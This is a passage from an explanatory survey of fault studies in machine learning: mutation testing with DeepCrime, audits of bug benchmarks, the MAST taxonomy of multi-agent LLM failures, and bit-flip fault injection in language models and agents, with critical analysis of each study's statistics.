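| 1% | 99.4, 99.6, 99.5, 99.3, 99.5 | 99.46 |
| 10% | 98.9, 99.1, 98.8, 99.0, 99.2 | 99.00 |

A common measure of the size of a difference is Cohen's d, which compares it with the usual variation between runs:

d = (mean of the original − mean of the mutant) / pooled standard deviation

With 1% wrong labels, d is 0.04 / 0.095, or about 0.4, and a standard t-test shows that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about half the time. With 10% wrong labels, d is 0.50 / 0.122, or about 4.1, and chance would produce a difference that large less than once in a thousand experiments. If the engineer requires a probability below 5% and a d of at least 0.5, the tests kill the second mutant but not the first. Both thresholds are needed because, with several hundred runs, even a drop of 0.04 percentage points would be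 statistically significant, though it might not matter to the depot.

DeepCrime can set the share of wrong labels automatically. It repeatedly halves the range of possible shares to find a mutant that the tests can detect, but not too easily.

A mutant may survive because the fault does little harm or because the tests are poor. Suppose the operator changes only the labels of barred sevens, and the test photographs include no barred sevens. The mutant would survive no matter how many times the engineer retrained the model, while the real depot sent parcels to the wrong towns. Partly for this reason, DeepCrime's scoring uses the training data as a reference, on the assumption that a model is most sensitive to the inputs it was trained on.

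The method is slow because each mutant has to be trained from scratch several times. In the experiments by Ahmed's team, generating the mutants for a single program sometimes took days. They cite two comparisons in which altering a trained network was about 61 and 150 times faster. This speed explains why researchers still alter trained networks, even though the alterations are only weakly linked to developers' mistakes.

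### Do the copies behave like real faults?

Ahmed and colleagues compared the consequences of mutants with those of 86 real faults, much as Arlat, Crouzet and colleagues had recommended for hardware. For each real fault, they had a faulty and a corrected version, and they made mutants from the corrected one, some with DeepCrime before training and others by altering the trained network. They trained the corrected and faulty versions and the DeepCrime mutants five times each. For every test input, they calculated how often the corrected network was right while the faulty or mutated one was wrong.

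If m is this share for the mutant and f is the share for the real fault, two measures compare them across all test inputs:

coupling strength = sum of min(m, f) / sum of m

similarity = sum of min(m, f) / sum of max(m, f)

Suppose the mutant gets three test images wrong in 80%, 40% and 0% of runs, and the model with the real fault gets them wrong in 60%, 40% and 60%. Taking the smaller value for each image gives a total of 1.0, and taking the larger gives 1.8. The mutant's own values add up to 1.2. Coupling strength is 1.0/1.2, or 0.83, so a test that catches the mutant will usually catch the real fault. Similarity is only 1.0/1.8, or 0.56, because the mutant does not reproduce the real fault's effect on the third image.

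Mutants made before training did significantly better on both measures than those made afterwards. This supports DeepCrime's approach, but the result only ranks two kinds of mutant, and the better kind could still resemble real faults poorly. The study also left out faults that crash the program. DeepCrime makes only one change at a time, whereas many of the real faults combined several mistakes.

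Jia and colleagues studied how bugs affect a program that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. The program has three versions, each built on a different framework. The researchers used a mutation tool for ordinary Python code to change lines in both the program and the frameworks, choosing only lines that run during training. Of the 1,832 resulting buggy copies, 1,101 (60%) ran to the end and produced output in the normal format, 727 crashed and four hung.

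Most of the versions that finished were about as accurate as the originals. A few had obvious symptoms that triggered no alarm, including one that reported an accuracy of 884,543. In another, a changed value ended training early, cutting the training time from about 60 seconds to six. Reversing a check on whether an item belongs to a list caused a crash in 58–84% of cases, depending on the framework, while changing a number or a true/false value caused one in 13–25%.

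The 60% is not an estimate of how many bugs cause silent failures, because some of the changes had no effect on the result. For instance, both branches of a decision could lead to the same calculation under the settings used. Such changes might still cause a failure under other settings. The researchers also trained each buggy version only once, so they could rarely tell whether a small loss of accuracy in one version came from the bug or from chance. Their results come from a single application, and changes to ordinary code can't represent mistakes such as wrong labels.

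The experiment nevertheless suggests that studies of real bugs suffer from what Jia and colleagues call survival bias. Developers are unlikely to notice or report a bug that makes a network only slightly worse, or no worse at the time. This also limits any attempt to compare mutants with real bugs, because the real counterparts of the mutants with the least noticeable effects are missing from the records.

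### How real are the recorded faults?

Researchers have turned some bug records into benchmarks, collections of paired faulty and corrected programs. They use these to evaluate tools, such as those that locate bugs in training programs. Jahangirova, Humbatova and colleagues (2024), in *Real Faults in Deep Learning Fault Benchmarks*, checked five such collections against the forum posts and code changes from which they came. Of 490 faults, they excluded 185, for example because the source was missing, the entry was a duplicate or the problem had nothing to do with deep learning. They tested the other 305 against four conditions, with the following results in the revised edition of the study:

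| Condition | Faults that meet it |
|---|---|
| The faulty code matches the source | 161 (52.8%) |
| The correction matches the source | 222 (72.8%) |
| The training data match the source | 219 (71.8%) |
| The training data are realistic | 130 (42.6%) |
| All four | 47 (15.4%) |

Some of the mismatches are large. One Stack Overflow user had a model for predicting toxicity that returned zero whenever the right answer was negative. The benchmark's creators trained a model on the numbers that the user had posted to illustrate the problem, arranged in eight columns, instead of using the user's data file. In another case, a user's digit-reading network was 10% accurate because of one mistake in preparing the data, and correcting it raised accuracy to 95%. The benchmark's correction also changes two of the network's activation functions and its batch size.

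Such changes are understandable, since 84% of the faults came from Stack Overflow, where posts often lack the full code or the data, and somebody has to fill the gaps to get a program that runs. But Jahangirova and colleagues point out that the result is not very different from a mutant made by hand. Four of the five benchmarks also came from researchers who were using them in their own studies, in most cases to test a tool they had built. They may have unconsciously filled the gaps in ways that suited the tool.

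The team next tried to reproduce 90 faults, running each faulty and corrected version 20 times. For faults in tensor shapes, they dropped the two conditions about training data, because the content of the data doesn't affect such faults. They reproduced 49 faults (54%), and 46 of these behaved the same way in all 20 runs. They could not reproduce 19 of the other 41 because of outdated software, which is little evidence of whether the original faults were real. The nine faults for which the correction made no statistically significant difference are more worrying.

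The audit depended on judgement, and some of its figures changed considerably between its two editions. In the December 2024 edition, Jahangirova and colleagues found that 58 of 314 faults (18.5%) met all four conditions, close to the later figure. But the share whose faulty code matched the source fell from 80.8% to 52.8% in the revision, and for SFData, the largest collection, it fell from 95.8% to 35.2%. Two researchers had divided the faults between them for the first edition, after a trial on 20, whereas two researchers independently analysed all of them for the revision. The conclusion that most benchmark faults differ from their sources is fairly secure, but the figures for individual conditions are less certain.

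The team also compared each of the 305 faults with DeepCrime's list of operators and concluded that DeepCrime could recreate 62 of them (20%), even if it were allowed to combine several changes. Excluding two collections raises the share to 43%. One consists of tensor-shape faults, for which DeepCrime has no operators, and the other uses TensorFlow directly, which DeepCrime does not support.

These findings also weaken the evidence that DeepCrime's mutants are realistic. Ahmed's team took 67 of their 86 real faults from three of the audited benchmarks. They selected faults they could run, but a fault can run and still differ from the one a developer reported. Their study may therefore partly compare DeepCrime's mutants with handmade copies of faults instead of the faults developers reported.

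Each step in building such a collection favours faults that are easy to see. Somebody has to notice the fault, describe it in public and receive a solution, and a researcher then has to reproduce it. Of the 49 faults reproduced in the audit, 29 were tensor-shape faults, which stop a program with an error message. The depot's wrong labels would probably not have reached a benchmark, because nobody had noticed them. A bug collection can therefore show that developers make a certain mistake, but the number of examples is weak evidence of how common the mistake is.

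Jahangirova and colleagues suggest observing developers at work and recording the intermediate versions of their models. This would be expensive, but it would capture mistakes that developers fix without asking anyone and before sharing their code. GitHub rarely contains these versions because developers tend to upload a model only once it works well.

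## Failures read from the execution logs of AI agents

Agents leave a fuller record of their mistakes than developers do. This record, called a trace, contains an agent's messages, tool calls and results in order. In a multi-agent system, where several agents divide a task, it also contains the agents' messages to one another. A researcher can read the trace and mark where the run went wrong, even if nobody reported a problem at the time.

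A trace can still omit information needed to explain a failure. Suppose the depot hands missing parcels to three agents. One searches the tracking database, another writes to the customer, and the third checks the letter before it goes out. The trace contains the search, the result, the draft and the checker's comments. It doesn't show that the database is a copy last updated on Monday. A reader who sees the agents declare a delivered parcel lost might attribute the error to poor checking, although every agent correctly handled the information it received.

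### Fourteen ways for a team of agents to fail

Many later studies of agent failures compare their results with MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, which *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) introduced. To build it, six experts read 150 traces, averaging more than 15,000 lines each. They used grounded theory, a social science method in which the categories come from the material instead of being fixed in advance. A reader writes a short description of each problem, compares it with earlier descriptions and merges those that match. The work stops when further traces add nothing new.

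The team then tested whether different people would apply the definitions in the same way. Annotators labelled five traces independently, discussed their disagreements and revised the definitions. They did this three times with new traces. Once the definitions were settled, the team used a language model to label a much larger collection, which now holds 1,642 traces from seven frameworks. These frameworks are software packages that assign roles to agents and pass messages between them.

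The current edition has 14 failure modes in three categories:

| Category | Failure mode | Share of labels |
|---|---|---|
| System design issues (44.2%) | Repeating steps already completed | 15.7% |
| | Not recognising when to stop | 12.4% |
| | Disobeying the task's requirements | 11.8% |
| | Losing the conversation history | 2.8% |
| | Disobeying the assigned role | 1.5% |
| Inter-agent misalignment (32.3%) | Acting against one's own stated reasoning | 13.2% |
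| | Drifting away from the task | 7.4% |
| | Failing to ask for clarification | 6.8% |
| | Restarting the conversation | 2.2% |
| | Ignoring another agent's input | 1.9% |
| | Withholding information | 0.85% |
| Task verification (23.5%) | Checking the result incorrectly | 9.1% |
| | Checking it incompletely or not at all | 8.2% |
| | Ending the task too early | 6.2% |

System design issues concern how the designer set up the task, roles and stopping rules. In one run, a user wanted a chess game that accepts standard notation such as "Qd4", but the agents wrote one that accepts pairs of coordinates. Inter-agent misalignment covers breakdowns in how agents exchange and use information. In another run, one agent had the username format that a phone service required but didn't pass it to the supervising agent, which didn't request it, and the login kept failing. Task verification covers poor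 checks of the result, such as when a reviewing agent confirms that a chess program compiles but never tests whether it follows the rules of chess.

The shares add up to 100%, so they are shares of all the labels, not of all the runs. This makes them hard to compare over time. If engineers halved the number of repeated steps and changed nothing else, the share of verification problems would rise from 23.5% to about 25.5%, even though the agents would be checking their work as before.

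The categories and their shares have changed between editions. The workshop version, *Why Do Multiagent Systems Fail?*, had 18 modes in four categories, based on five systems. A later edition had the present 14 modes but called the first category "specification issues". *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) quotes that edition's shares as 41.77%, 36.94% and 21.30%, from just over 200 traces. With 1,642 traces, the three categories stayed in the same order, but the share for inter-agent misalignment fell by more than four points.

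Such shifts are unsurprising, because the mix of failures depends on the system. Cemri, Pan and colleagues found that repeated steps were especially common in a framework called OpenManus, whereas agents working on AppWorld, a set of everyday tasks in simulated apps, often stopped too early. Adding more OpenManus runs to the collection would therefore raise the share of repeated steps. Because the researchers chose the frameworks and tasks, the table can't be used to estimate how agents fail in general use.

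### People wrote the definitions, a model applied them

Two measures of agreement support the quality of MAST's labels. The human annotators agreed with one another at an average Cohen's kappa of 0.88. The language model, OpenAI's o1, agreed with human labels in 94% of decisions, with a kappa of 0.77. Because the model labeled most of the data, the lower kappa is the one that applies to most labels.

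The human agreement figure comes from the 15 traces labelled over three rounds. The annotators discussed the definitions between rounds, so the figure measures agreement within a trained group, as does the improved figure for Morovati's three labellers. It also provides very little evidence about the rare modes. Fifteen traces may well contain no case of an agent withholding information, in which case the annotators agreed only that it was absent.

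The model's 94% sounds better than it is, because most modes are absent from most traces. The two reported figures are enough to work out how much agreement chance alone would have produced. If c is the chance agreement, then

0.77 = (0.94 − c) / (1 − c)

c = (0.94 − 0.77) / (1 − 0.77) = 0.17 / 0.23 ≈ 0.74

Chance alone would thus have produced about 74% agreement. If the human and the model marked modes as present equally often, each did so in about 15% of decisions, since 0.15² + 0.85² is roughly 0.74. A labeller who marked every mode absent in every trace would then be right about 85% of the time but have a kappa of zero.

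The errors on modes that were present matter more to anyone using the shares. The model found 77% of the failures that humans had marked, and 83% of the failures it reported matched a human label. That is good enough to identify the common modes, but it is a weak basis for ranking modes with similar shares, such as incorrect checking (9.1%) and incomplete checking (8.2%), especially if the model confuses those two more often than others.

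Readers outside the original group can also interpret the written definitions differently. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) matched three of its own failures to MAST. Two fitted a category easily. In the third, the agents settled on a midpoint between their estimates, which matched no single mode. The paper lists mode 2.4 as the closest and describes it as agents reaching different interpretations of the same target, but in MAST, mode 2.4 is withholding information.

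### Is the design at fault, or the model?

Cemri, Pan and colleagues concluded that many failures come from the design of the system and not only from the limits of the language model, but the labels can't establish this. The most common failure mode, repeating completed steps, is classed under system design because a better stopping rule might prevent it. A more capable model might also detect that the work was already done, so putting the mode in that category assumes part of the conclusion.

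The team therefore kept the model the same and changed the design of ChatDev, a framework whose agents play the staff of a software company. Some junior agents had been making decisions that belonged to their superiors, so the team rewrote the role instructions to give the superiors the last word. The success rate on a set of programming tasks rose from 25.0% to 34.4%. When the team instead changed the workflow so that agents kept revising until the agent playing the chief technology officer confirmed that they had dealt with every review comment, the rate reached 40.6%.

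An intervention like this is better evidence of a cause than any number of labels, but this test was small. The smallest number of tasks that fits all three percentages is 32, with 8, 11 and 13 successes. If there were 32 tasks, the new instructions may have gained three successes and lost none. Even then, if chance alone decided which version each of those three tasks favoured, all three would favour the same version a quarter of the time. For the five extra successes under the new order of work, the same calculation gives one in sixteen. On HumanEval, an older set of short programming problems on which ChatDev already scored about 90%, neither change added as much as two points.

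*MASLab* (Huang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) made a broader comparison by running different agent designs on the same models. With Llama 3.3, a model from late 2024, ten multi-agent methods averaged between 53.8% and 63.6% across ten benchmarks. The model on its own averaged 58.9%, and three of the ten methods scored lower than that. Qwen 2.5, another model of that period, averaged 62.1% on its own. In these tests, the choice of model affected scores about as much as the agent design did.

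Huang and colleagues also found that some apparent failures came from the scoring. On a set of mathematics problems, one system scored 79.0% when a language model extracted and compared the final answers, and 25.6% when a fixed rule did so. The language-model methods agreed with human judgements more than 98% of the time, compared with 65% for the best rule. An annotator who starts from the runs that such a rule marked as failures will be looking for mistakes in many correct solutions.

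MAST's models, which include GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, came out between 2023 and early 2025. Several of the same researchers have since tested the 14-mode list with newer ones. Cemri, Cojocaru and colleagues (2026), in *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them*, gave GPT-5 a set of 50 real software bugs to fix, using SWE-agent, a program that lets a model edit and run code. They changed only what the model did at set checkpoints:

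| At each checkpoint | Bugs fixed |
|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 25 of 50 |
| The model criticises its own work freely | 30 of 50 |
| The model checks its work against MAST's 14 modes | 34 of 50 |

This supports the earlier claim about design, because the experiment changed the system around the model. It also tested whether MAST's descriptions still fit. However, it was run only once, and the difference between free criticism and the checklist was only four bugs. The same checklist had a smaller effect on Claude Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code, a coding agent that already checks its own edits. It raised the share of bugs fixed from 64.0% to 67.3%, averaged over three runs. The checklist's usefulness shows that newer models still make some mistakes of these kinds, but neither experiment repeats MAST's count, so the shares in the table may no longer hold for current models.

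### How many traces are enough?

Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, studied debates between three, five or seven agents. The agents first answered a question independently, then read one another's answers and reasons and could revise their own, for up to five rounds. Of 7,300 attempts, 3,543 ended with a wrong answer, and 3,211 of these had lasted more than one round. The study therefore had enough material to test how sample size affects a taxonomy.

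The researchers fixed six broad categories in advance and derived the detailed labels from the runs. A language model, GPT-5.4-nano, summarised each failed run and proposed three to eight short descriptions of what had gone wrong, with evidence. The pipeline merged near-duplicates, assigned the remaining descriptions to the six categories, and grouped those that fitted none of them. Another model then decided whether to create a new label for each group. The study's appendix counts 26 detailed labels, though the main text counts them differently. Three of the largest labels are subdivided further.

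Pitre and colleagues then drew random samples from the 3,211 runs and checked how much of the taxonomy each sample would have revealed:

| Failed runs in the sample | Detailed labels found |
|---|---|
| 50 | 80.8% |
| 200 | 91.9% |
| 500 | 95.4% |
| 2,000 | 99.2% |

All six broad categories appeared with only 50 runs. As more runs are examined, fewer new classes appear, a pattern called saturation. The details that small samples miss are mostly rare events. For example, agents misread a tool's output in just 14 of the 3,211 runs. The experts built MAST from 150 runs, and a random sample of that size would miss all 14 about half the time. A failure's absence from a list based on 150 runs is therefore weak evidence that it doesn't occur, though it suggests that the failure isn't common in the systems sampled.

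The full set of runs recovers 100% of the labels by construction, because the researchers built the taxonomy from those runs. The curve shows how quickly a smaller sample approaches their list, but not whether the list is complete. A separate test with people gives better evidence of completeness. Annotators described the problems in 200 failed runs in their own words before they saw the taxonomy, and 93.4% of the errors they described matched one of its detailed labels. Coverage is high for debates, but the study did not include agents that write software over many hours or share files, and these agents could fail in ways that do not appear in debates.

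The paper's structured procedure agreed fairly well with the settled human labels, with an F1 score (a combined measure of missed and false labels, where 1 is perfect) of 0.91 for broad categories and 0.84 for detailed ones. When the researchers instead gave several language models a whole transcript and asked for the labels, the results were uneven and often poor, particularly for detailed labels. The taxonomy and the models differ from MAST's, so this doesn't refute the agreement that MAST's team measured, but a model that labels accurately with one list of failures may not do so with another.

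The main finding is that agents usually fail because they do not correct a mistake, rather than because they make one. Failures of recovery or correction occurred in 94.9% of the failed runs, but this category is so broad that a debate ending with the wrong answer will nearly always fall into it. It covers any group that fails to detect, repair or preserve the better-supported answer after an error, disagreement or chance for correction.

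Comparing failed runs with successful ones is more informative than studying failed runs alone, because a label that is equally common in both groups can't explain the difference in outcome. Of 500 debates that ended with the right answer, 91.2% contained at least one error.

| Type of error | Successful debates | Failed debates |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty reasoning or misunderstanding of the task | 35% | 35% |
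| Misuse of tools or evidence | 39% | 38% |
| Agreement before anyone has verified the answer | 20% | 71% |
| Keeping a wrong interpretation after a correction appears | 8% | 60% |

Faulty reasoning appears in a third of the failed traces, so someone who read only those might blame it for the failures. The last two rows are better candidates for a cause, but the comparison is not entirely fair, because the model labelled failed debates using instructions that assumed a failure and labelled successful ones without knowing the outcome. This difference probably explains why, elsewhere in the data, communication errors are almost twice as common in successful debates. Pitre and colleagues therefore interpret only large gaps.

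They also compared designs on the same questions. Letting agents retrieve evidence cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4% on two sets of questions that require several facts. Neither increasing the number of agents from three to seven nor giving them explicit roles made a significant difference. The result on roles contrasts with ChatDev's gain from clearer role instructions, although a debate and a simulated software company use roles for different purposes. Together, the two studies strengthen the claim about design but also narrow it, since some design changes prevent many failures while others mostly change which failures occur.

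### A new list for each system

A fixed taxonomy fits some systems badly. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) examines teams of agents that act for different parties and keep their own private records. Three of MAST's failure modes, including loss of the conversation history, require a process that all the agents share, so they don't occur in these teams. Some failures that do occur are missing from MAST, such as when one agent has a capability that the others never discover.

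The 2026 study that tested GPT-5 on software bugs generates a separate taxonomy for each system. Its method, AdaMAST, sets only three groups in advance: failures of the system as a whole, of a particular role and of the subject matter. Language models read the system's traces, propose named failure codes with evidence and remove duplicates. Four models then label five unseen traces. If their average agreement (kappa) is below 0.75, or the codes leave too many failures uncovered, the procedure merges, adds or redefines codes and repeats the test, for up to five rounds.

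Agreement between the four models shows that they can apply the codes consistently, but they could all share the same misunderstanding. Cemri and colleagues acknowledge this, and they also compared the codes with the judgements of four human experts on 117 traces from an existing collection, TRAIL. Models using the generated codes agreed with the experts at a kappa of 0.682, compared with 0.516 when the same models, given the same instructions, used TRAIL's own 20 handwritten categories. These results show that models can generate a usable list without human labels on each trace. Both figures measure agreement on broad areas of failure, so they are weaker evidence that the detailed codes are right.

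The lists for the six domains had little in common. Their average overlap, the number of shared codes divided by the number of distinct codes across the two lists, was 0.14. Two lists of 20 codes would get that score if they shared five. When the researchers mapped the codes to broader families of failure, the overlap rose to 0.50. This fits the pattern in the debates, where a small sample was enough for the broad categories but not for the details.

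So far, the tailored lists have been only a little more useful than MAST's fixed one. In the test with 50 software bugs, GPT-5 fixed 35 with a tailored checklist, one more than with MAST's. The team also used failure lists to guide an automatic search for better agent designs. On 655 held-out mathematics and physics problems, the design found with the tailored list solved 91.9%, compared with 89.5% for MAST and 87.9% for free-form criticism, though each figure comes from a single search. A gain of two or three points may make a tailored list worth generating when the goal is to improve one system, but comparing several systems requires codes that mean the same thing in all of them.

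Even for a single system, a list of failures can go out of date quickly. By the 92nd step of that search, 12 of the 28 codes in use midway no longer occurred, but other failures had replaced them, so the number of codes recorded at each step had stayed about the same. When Cemri and colleagues weighted the failures by severity, the total had fallen by 23%, so the remaining failures were less serious on average. Some codes may have disappeared because their definitions changed, since the procedure revised the list twice during the search.

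## Experiments that flip bits in a model's numbers

Fault injection starts from a known cause, whereas someone reading an agent's trace has to infer what caused a failure. One of the simplest faults to inject into a learned component is a flipped bit, a 0 that becomes a 1 or the reverse. Radiation, ageing circuits and manufacturing defects can flip bits in a working computer.

Such faults are too rare on any one machine to study by waiting for them. In *TreeFI*, Bires, Traiola and colleagues (2026) compare the alternatives. Exposing a chip to radiation is realistic, but it requires a special facility and the chip itself. Simulating the circuits requires their detailed design and usually takes much more computation. Flipping bits in software is less accurate, but it works for any hardware and can begin before the final chip exists.

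Experimenters flip bits in two kinds of number, weights and activations. A weight is set during training and kept in the computer's memory, so a flipped bit makes it wrong for every input until someone reloads the model. An activation is computed from a particular input, so a flipped bit makes it wrong only once, although later calculations may carry the error forward. At the parcel depot, a flipped weight could affect every postcode until the next restart, while a flipped activation would affect one.

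Hardware protects stored data better than it protects calculations. Many memories store extra bits, called an error-correcting code, to repair damaged data. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) reports that the most common codes can correct one wrong bit and detect two, but cannot detect mistakes made during a calculation.

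### What one flip does

Many models use 16-bit floating-point numbers. In the format called float16, one bit holds the sign, five hold an exponent E and ten hold a fraction F. For ordinary values,

value = ± 2^(E − 15) × (1 + F/1024)

The number 0.5 has E = 14 and F = 0. Flipping different bits has very different effects:

| Flipped bit | Sign, exponent, fraction | Value |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 01110 0000000000 | 0.5 |
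| Lowest fraction bit | 0 01110 0000000001 | about 0.5005 |
| Sign bit | 1 01110 0000000000 | −0.5 |
| Lowest exponent bit | 0 01111 0000000000 | 1 |
| Top exponent bit | 0 11110 0000000000 | 32,768 |

The effect of a flip also depends on the original value. The top exponent bit of 3 is 1, so flipping it shrinks the number to about 0.00003. Flipping the same bit of 1.5 produces NaN ("not a number"), and almost any calculation that uses a NaN returns another one.

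*TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives a general rule for finite values. Changing exponent bit j, counting from zero at the lowest, from 0 to 1 multiplies the number by 2^(2^j), and changing it from 1 to 0 divides the number by the same factor. For the top exponent bit in float16, j is 4 and the factor is 65,536. Another 16-bit format, bfloat16, has eight exponent bits and seven fraction bits. The factor for its top exponent bit is 2^128, so changing that bit from 0 to 1 turns 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10^38.

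A network can mask even a large error. Suppose the depot's model gives a digit a score of 0.94 for "7" and 0.05 for "4". A flip that changes the scores to 0.80 and 0.15 doesn't change the postcode. Some functions inside a network limit their outputs to a fixed range, which caps the size of an error. Some weights also play no part in a given answer. In a mixture-of-experts model, a component called a router sends each input to only a few of many sub-networks, so a flipped weight in any of the others doesn't affect the answer.

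### How many flips are enough?

A model has far too many combinations of input, number and bit to test them all, so researchers flip a random sample. If p is the true share of flips that change the output and e is the acceptable margin of error, they need about

n = z² p(1 − p) / e²

injections, where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. Nobody knows p in advance, but p(1 − p) is largest when p is 0.5. For a margin of one percentage point, this worst case gives n = 1.96² × 0.25 / 0.01² = 9,604.

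A sample of that size is much less informative about rare outcomes. If one flip in a thousand made the depot's model misread nearly every postcode, 9,604 injections would include only nine or ten such flips. A margin of one percentage point is too wide to be useful for a rate of 0.1%. To measure that rate to within a tenth of its value, the researcher would need about 384,000 injections. Even if none of the 9,604 flips had a severe effect, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.03%.

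The formula applies to a single overall rate. Estimating a separate rate for each bit of each layer requires a sample for each, so the total grows quickly. For the activations of ResNet8, a small image classifier, an established sampling method needed 740,354 injections and took over seven hours. Bires and colleagues cut this to 34,934 injections and 28 minutes by sorting the activations into ranges in which flipping a given bit changes the number by a similar amount. Their method uses more injections for ranges that are common or whose outcome is hard to predict, then weights each range's failure rate by how often its values occur. ResNet8 is small enough to test exhaustively, with 9.4 million injections, and against that test the average errors were well within the one-point target. The method depends on sensible settings, since 28 of the 88 combinations they tried missed the target for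 at least one layer and bit.

### From image classifiers to language models

Early experiments of this kind used image classifiers. Altenbernd and colleagues count Li and others (2017) among the first to study silent data corruption in the specialised chips that run neural networks. Li and others showed that a model's sensitivity depends on its design, its number format and the position of the flipped bit. Researchers can run similar experiments with software tools such as Ares (2018), TensorFI and PyTorchFI.

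Faults can occur at more moments in a language model, because it produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and uses each token to choose the next. *Not All Errors Are Equal* (Huang, Di and Li, 2026) introduces LLMFI, a tool that controls both when and where a fault occurs. It uses hooks, which are functions that the PyTorch framework runs just before or after a layer. A hook before the layer flips a bit in a weight, and one after it flips a bit in the layer's output. The tool also makes the model always choose the highest-scoring token. Without a flip, the same prompt then gives the same answer every time, so any difference must come from the flip.

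The team tested three models with between 3.8 and 8.5 billion weights, all released in 2023 or 2024: Phi-3.5-mini, DeepSeek's 7B chat model and Google's Gemma 7B. The 13 tasks ranged from multiple-choice questions to mathematics and programming. For each question, the team made ten random injections at each of three stages: while the model read the prompt, while it produced the first token, and at a random later token. The following are average accuracies for the three models on two of the tasks:

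| Fault | Yes/no questions (BoolQ) | Short programs (HumanEval) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.7% | 42.4% |
| Activation, while reading the prompt | 82.8% | 40.2% |
| Weight, while reading the prompt | 82.1% | 38.2% |
| Activation, first token | 79.5% | 38.5% |
| Weight, first token | 83.1% | 37.4% |
| Activation, later token | 83.7% | 42.0% |
| Weight, later token | 83.7% | 41.9% |

On the yes/no questions, the first token is the answer, so a later flip can't change it. In the programs, which are longer, a flipped weight does more damage than a flipped activation because the weight stays wrong while the model writes the rest.

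These averages look mild because they combine many harmless flips with a few very damaging ones. Phi answered 84.0% of the BoolQ questions correctly without a fault and 82.7% when a random bit flipped in its activations while it processed the prompt. When Huang and colleagues always flipped the top exponent bit, accuracy fell to 62.8%. A random flip hits that bit one time in 16, and a sixteenth of the 21-point drop is 1.3 points, about equal to the average loss. For the other bits, they report accuracies between 80.5% and 92.9%. The upper figure is doubtful, because a flip is unlikely to make a model nine points more accurate.

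The number format affects the damage for the same reason. Models that used whole numbers of limited size recovered best, followed by those that used float16, float32 and bfloat16, in that order. A flip can change a whole number only within a fixed range. Float32 and bfloat16 both have eight exponent bits, but bfloat16 has half as many bits in total, so a random flip is twice as likely to hit an exponent bit.

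The results by layer are less settled. Each model is a stack of similar blocks. In each block, an attention part combines information from different tokens, and a second part expands each token's list of numbers and then shrinks it. LLMFI's flips did slightly more harm in the last three or four blocks, where few layers remain to dampen the error. Within the last block, the shrinking layer was the most fragile. A flip there reduced accuracy on BoolQ to 76.8% for Phi, 72.1% for DeepSeek and 74.6% for Gemma. Huang and colleagues suggest that shrinking concentrates an error in fewer numbers.

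In *ReaLM*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2025) also found the shrinking layer fragile in two older models, OPT-1.3B and LLaMA-2-7B, but they explain it differently. A normalisation step after this layer rescales the numbers by their average and spread, so one huge value distorts all the others. The output layer of the attention part was similarly fragile in their tests. Their explanation fits those models better because normalisation also follows this layer, even though it shrinks nothing. However, they found the early blocks more vulnerable than the late ones, the opposite of LLMFI's result. They flipped a high bit in 32-bit whole numbers throughout a block while the model read the prompt, whereas Huang and colleagues flipped one bit at the first token. A ranking of layers from one experiment is therefore a poor guide to which layers to protect under different conditions.

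A protective measure can also do more harm than the faults it guards against. Huang and colleagues switched Phi's shrinking layers to 8-bit whole numbers. On ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions, accuracy after a first-token fault rose from 81.8% to 83.0%, but accuracy without a fault fell from 85.2% to 84.4%. On these figures, the change would improve average accuracy only if such a fault struck more than about two questions in five. Producing the first token twice and comparing the copies looks more practical. It caught 82% of the flips that would have reduced accuracy and delayed the first token by about 3%.

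### When the faulty model runs an agent

An agent has more chances to correct an error after its model produces a bad output. *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?* (Rubey, Coalson and colleagues, 2026) examined 6,814 runs of 218 tasks, and more than 4,300 of those runs contained a fault. For each faulty run, the researchers chose one weight at random, flipped two of its bits and left them flipped until the run ended. The agents' tools worked normally. The main model was Qwen3.6-27B, which the researchers compared with Qwen3.8-27B and Granite 4.1-30B.

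The agent study flipped two bits because memory can usually correct one. In LLMFI's earlier tests of Phi, a second flip in the same weight more than doubled the drop in accuracy. Average accuracy over 13 tasks was 65.5% without a fault, 64.0% after one flip and 61.9% after two. But the common error-correcting codes also detect two wrong bits, so on a machine that uses one, the fault in the agent study would normally trigger an alert instead of failing silently.

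AgentDojo was the only one of the three sets of tasks that gave agents several turns to recover. Rubey and colleagues counted malformed tool calls, which the tool cannot process, and runaway repetition, in which the model repeats one token until it reaches its output limit.

| Model | Malformed tool calls | Recovery | Runaway repetition | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 11.0% | 24.4% | 11.3% | 0% |
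| Qwen3.8-27B | 61.4% | 25.9% | 1.3% | 0% |
| Granite 4.1-30B | 2.3% | 3.3% | 4.8% | 0% |

Recovery here means that the agent still completed the task correctly. Some agents noticed that the change they wanted had not happened and tried again. Others compared the failed call with the tool's description and corrected the format. The recovery rates for runaway repetition are zero partly because AgentDojo ends a run when a turn contains no valid action. A system that restarted the turn might do better, although it would still be using the damaged weight.

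The 61.4% for Qwen3.8 is surprisingly high. If the weights are 16-bit numbers, two random flips include the top exponent bit only one time in eight, and most other flips seem to do little harm. The model may produce some of the malformed calls even without the fault. The paper also describes the rates as shares of runs in one place and shares of tool calls in another, so it is unclear what the percentage measures.

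Over all three sets of tasks, the faults increased the average number of output tokens by 38.0%. Runs with runaway repetition accounted for 96% of the extra tokens, and on AgentDojo no such run recovered. The increase is therefore mostly waste, although Rubey and colleagues present it as output the model needed to recover. Its size depends on how many tokens the operator allows per turn. On a set of smart-home commands, output rose by 51.3% while accuracy fell only from 75.6% to 71.4%.

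Runaway repetition is easy to detect, but a check of the tool call's format would miss other failures. In some runs, the model wrote fluently and made a valid tool call, but the action was wrong. In one case it misinterpreted a number, in another it changed a transaction without justification, and in a third it reported a problem to the wrong recipient. The study gives these as examples and leaves measuring how common they are to later work.

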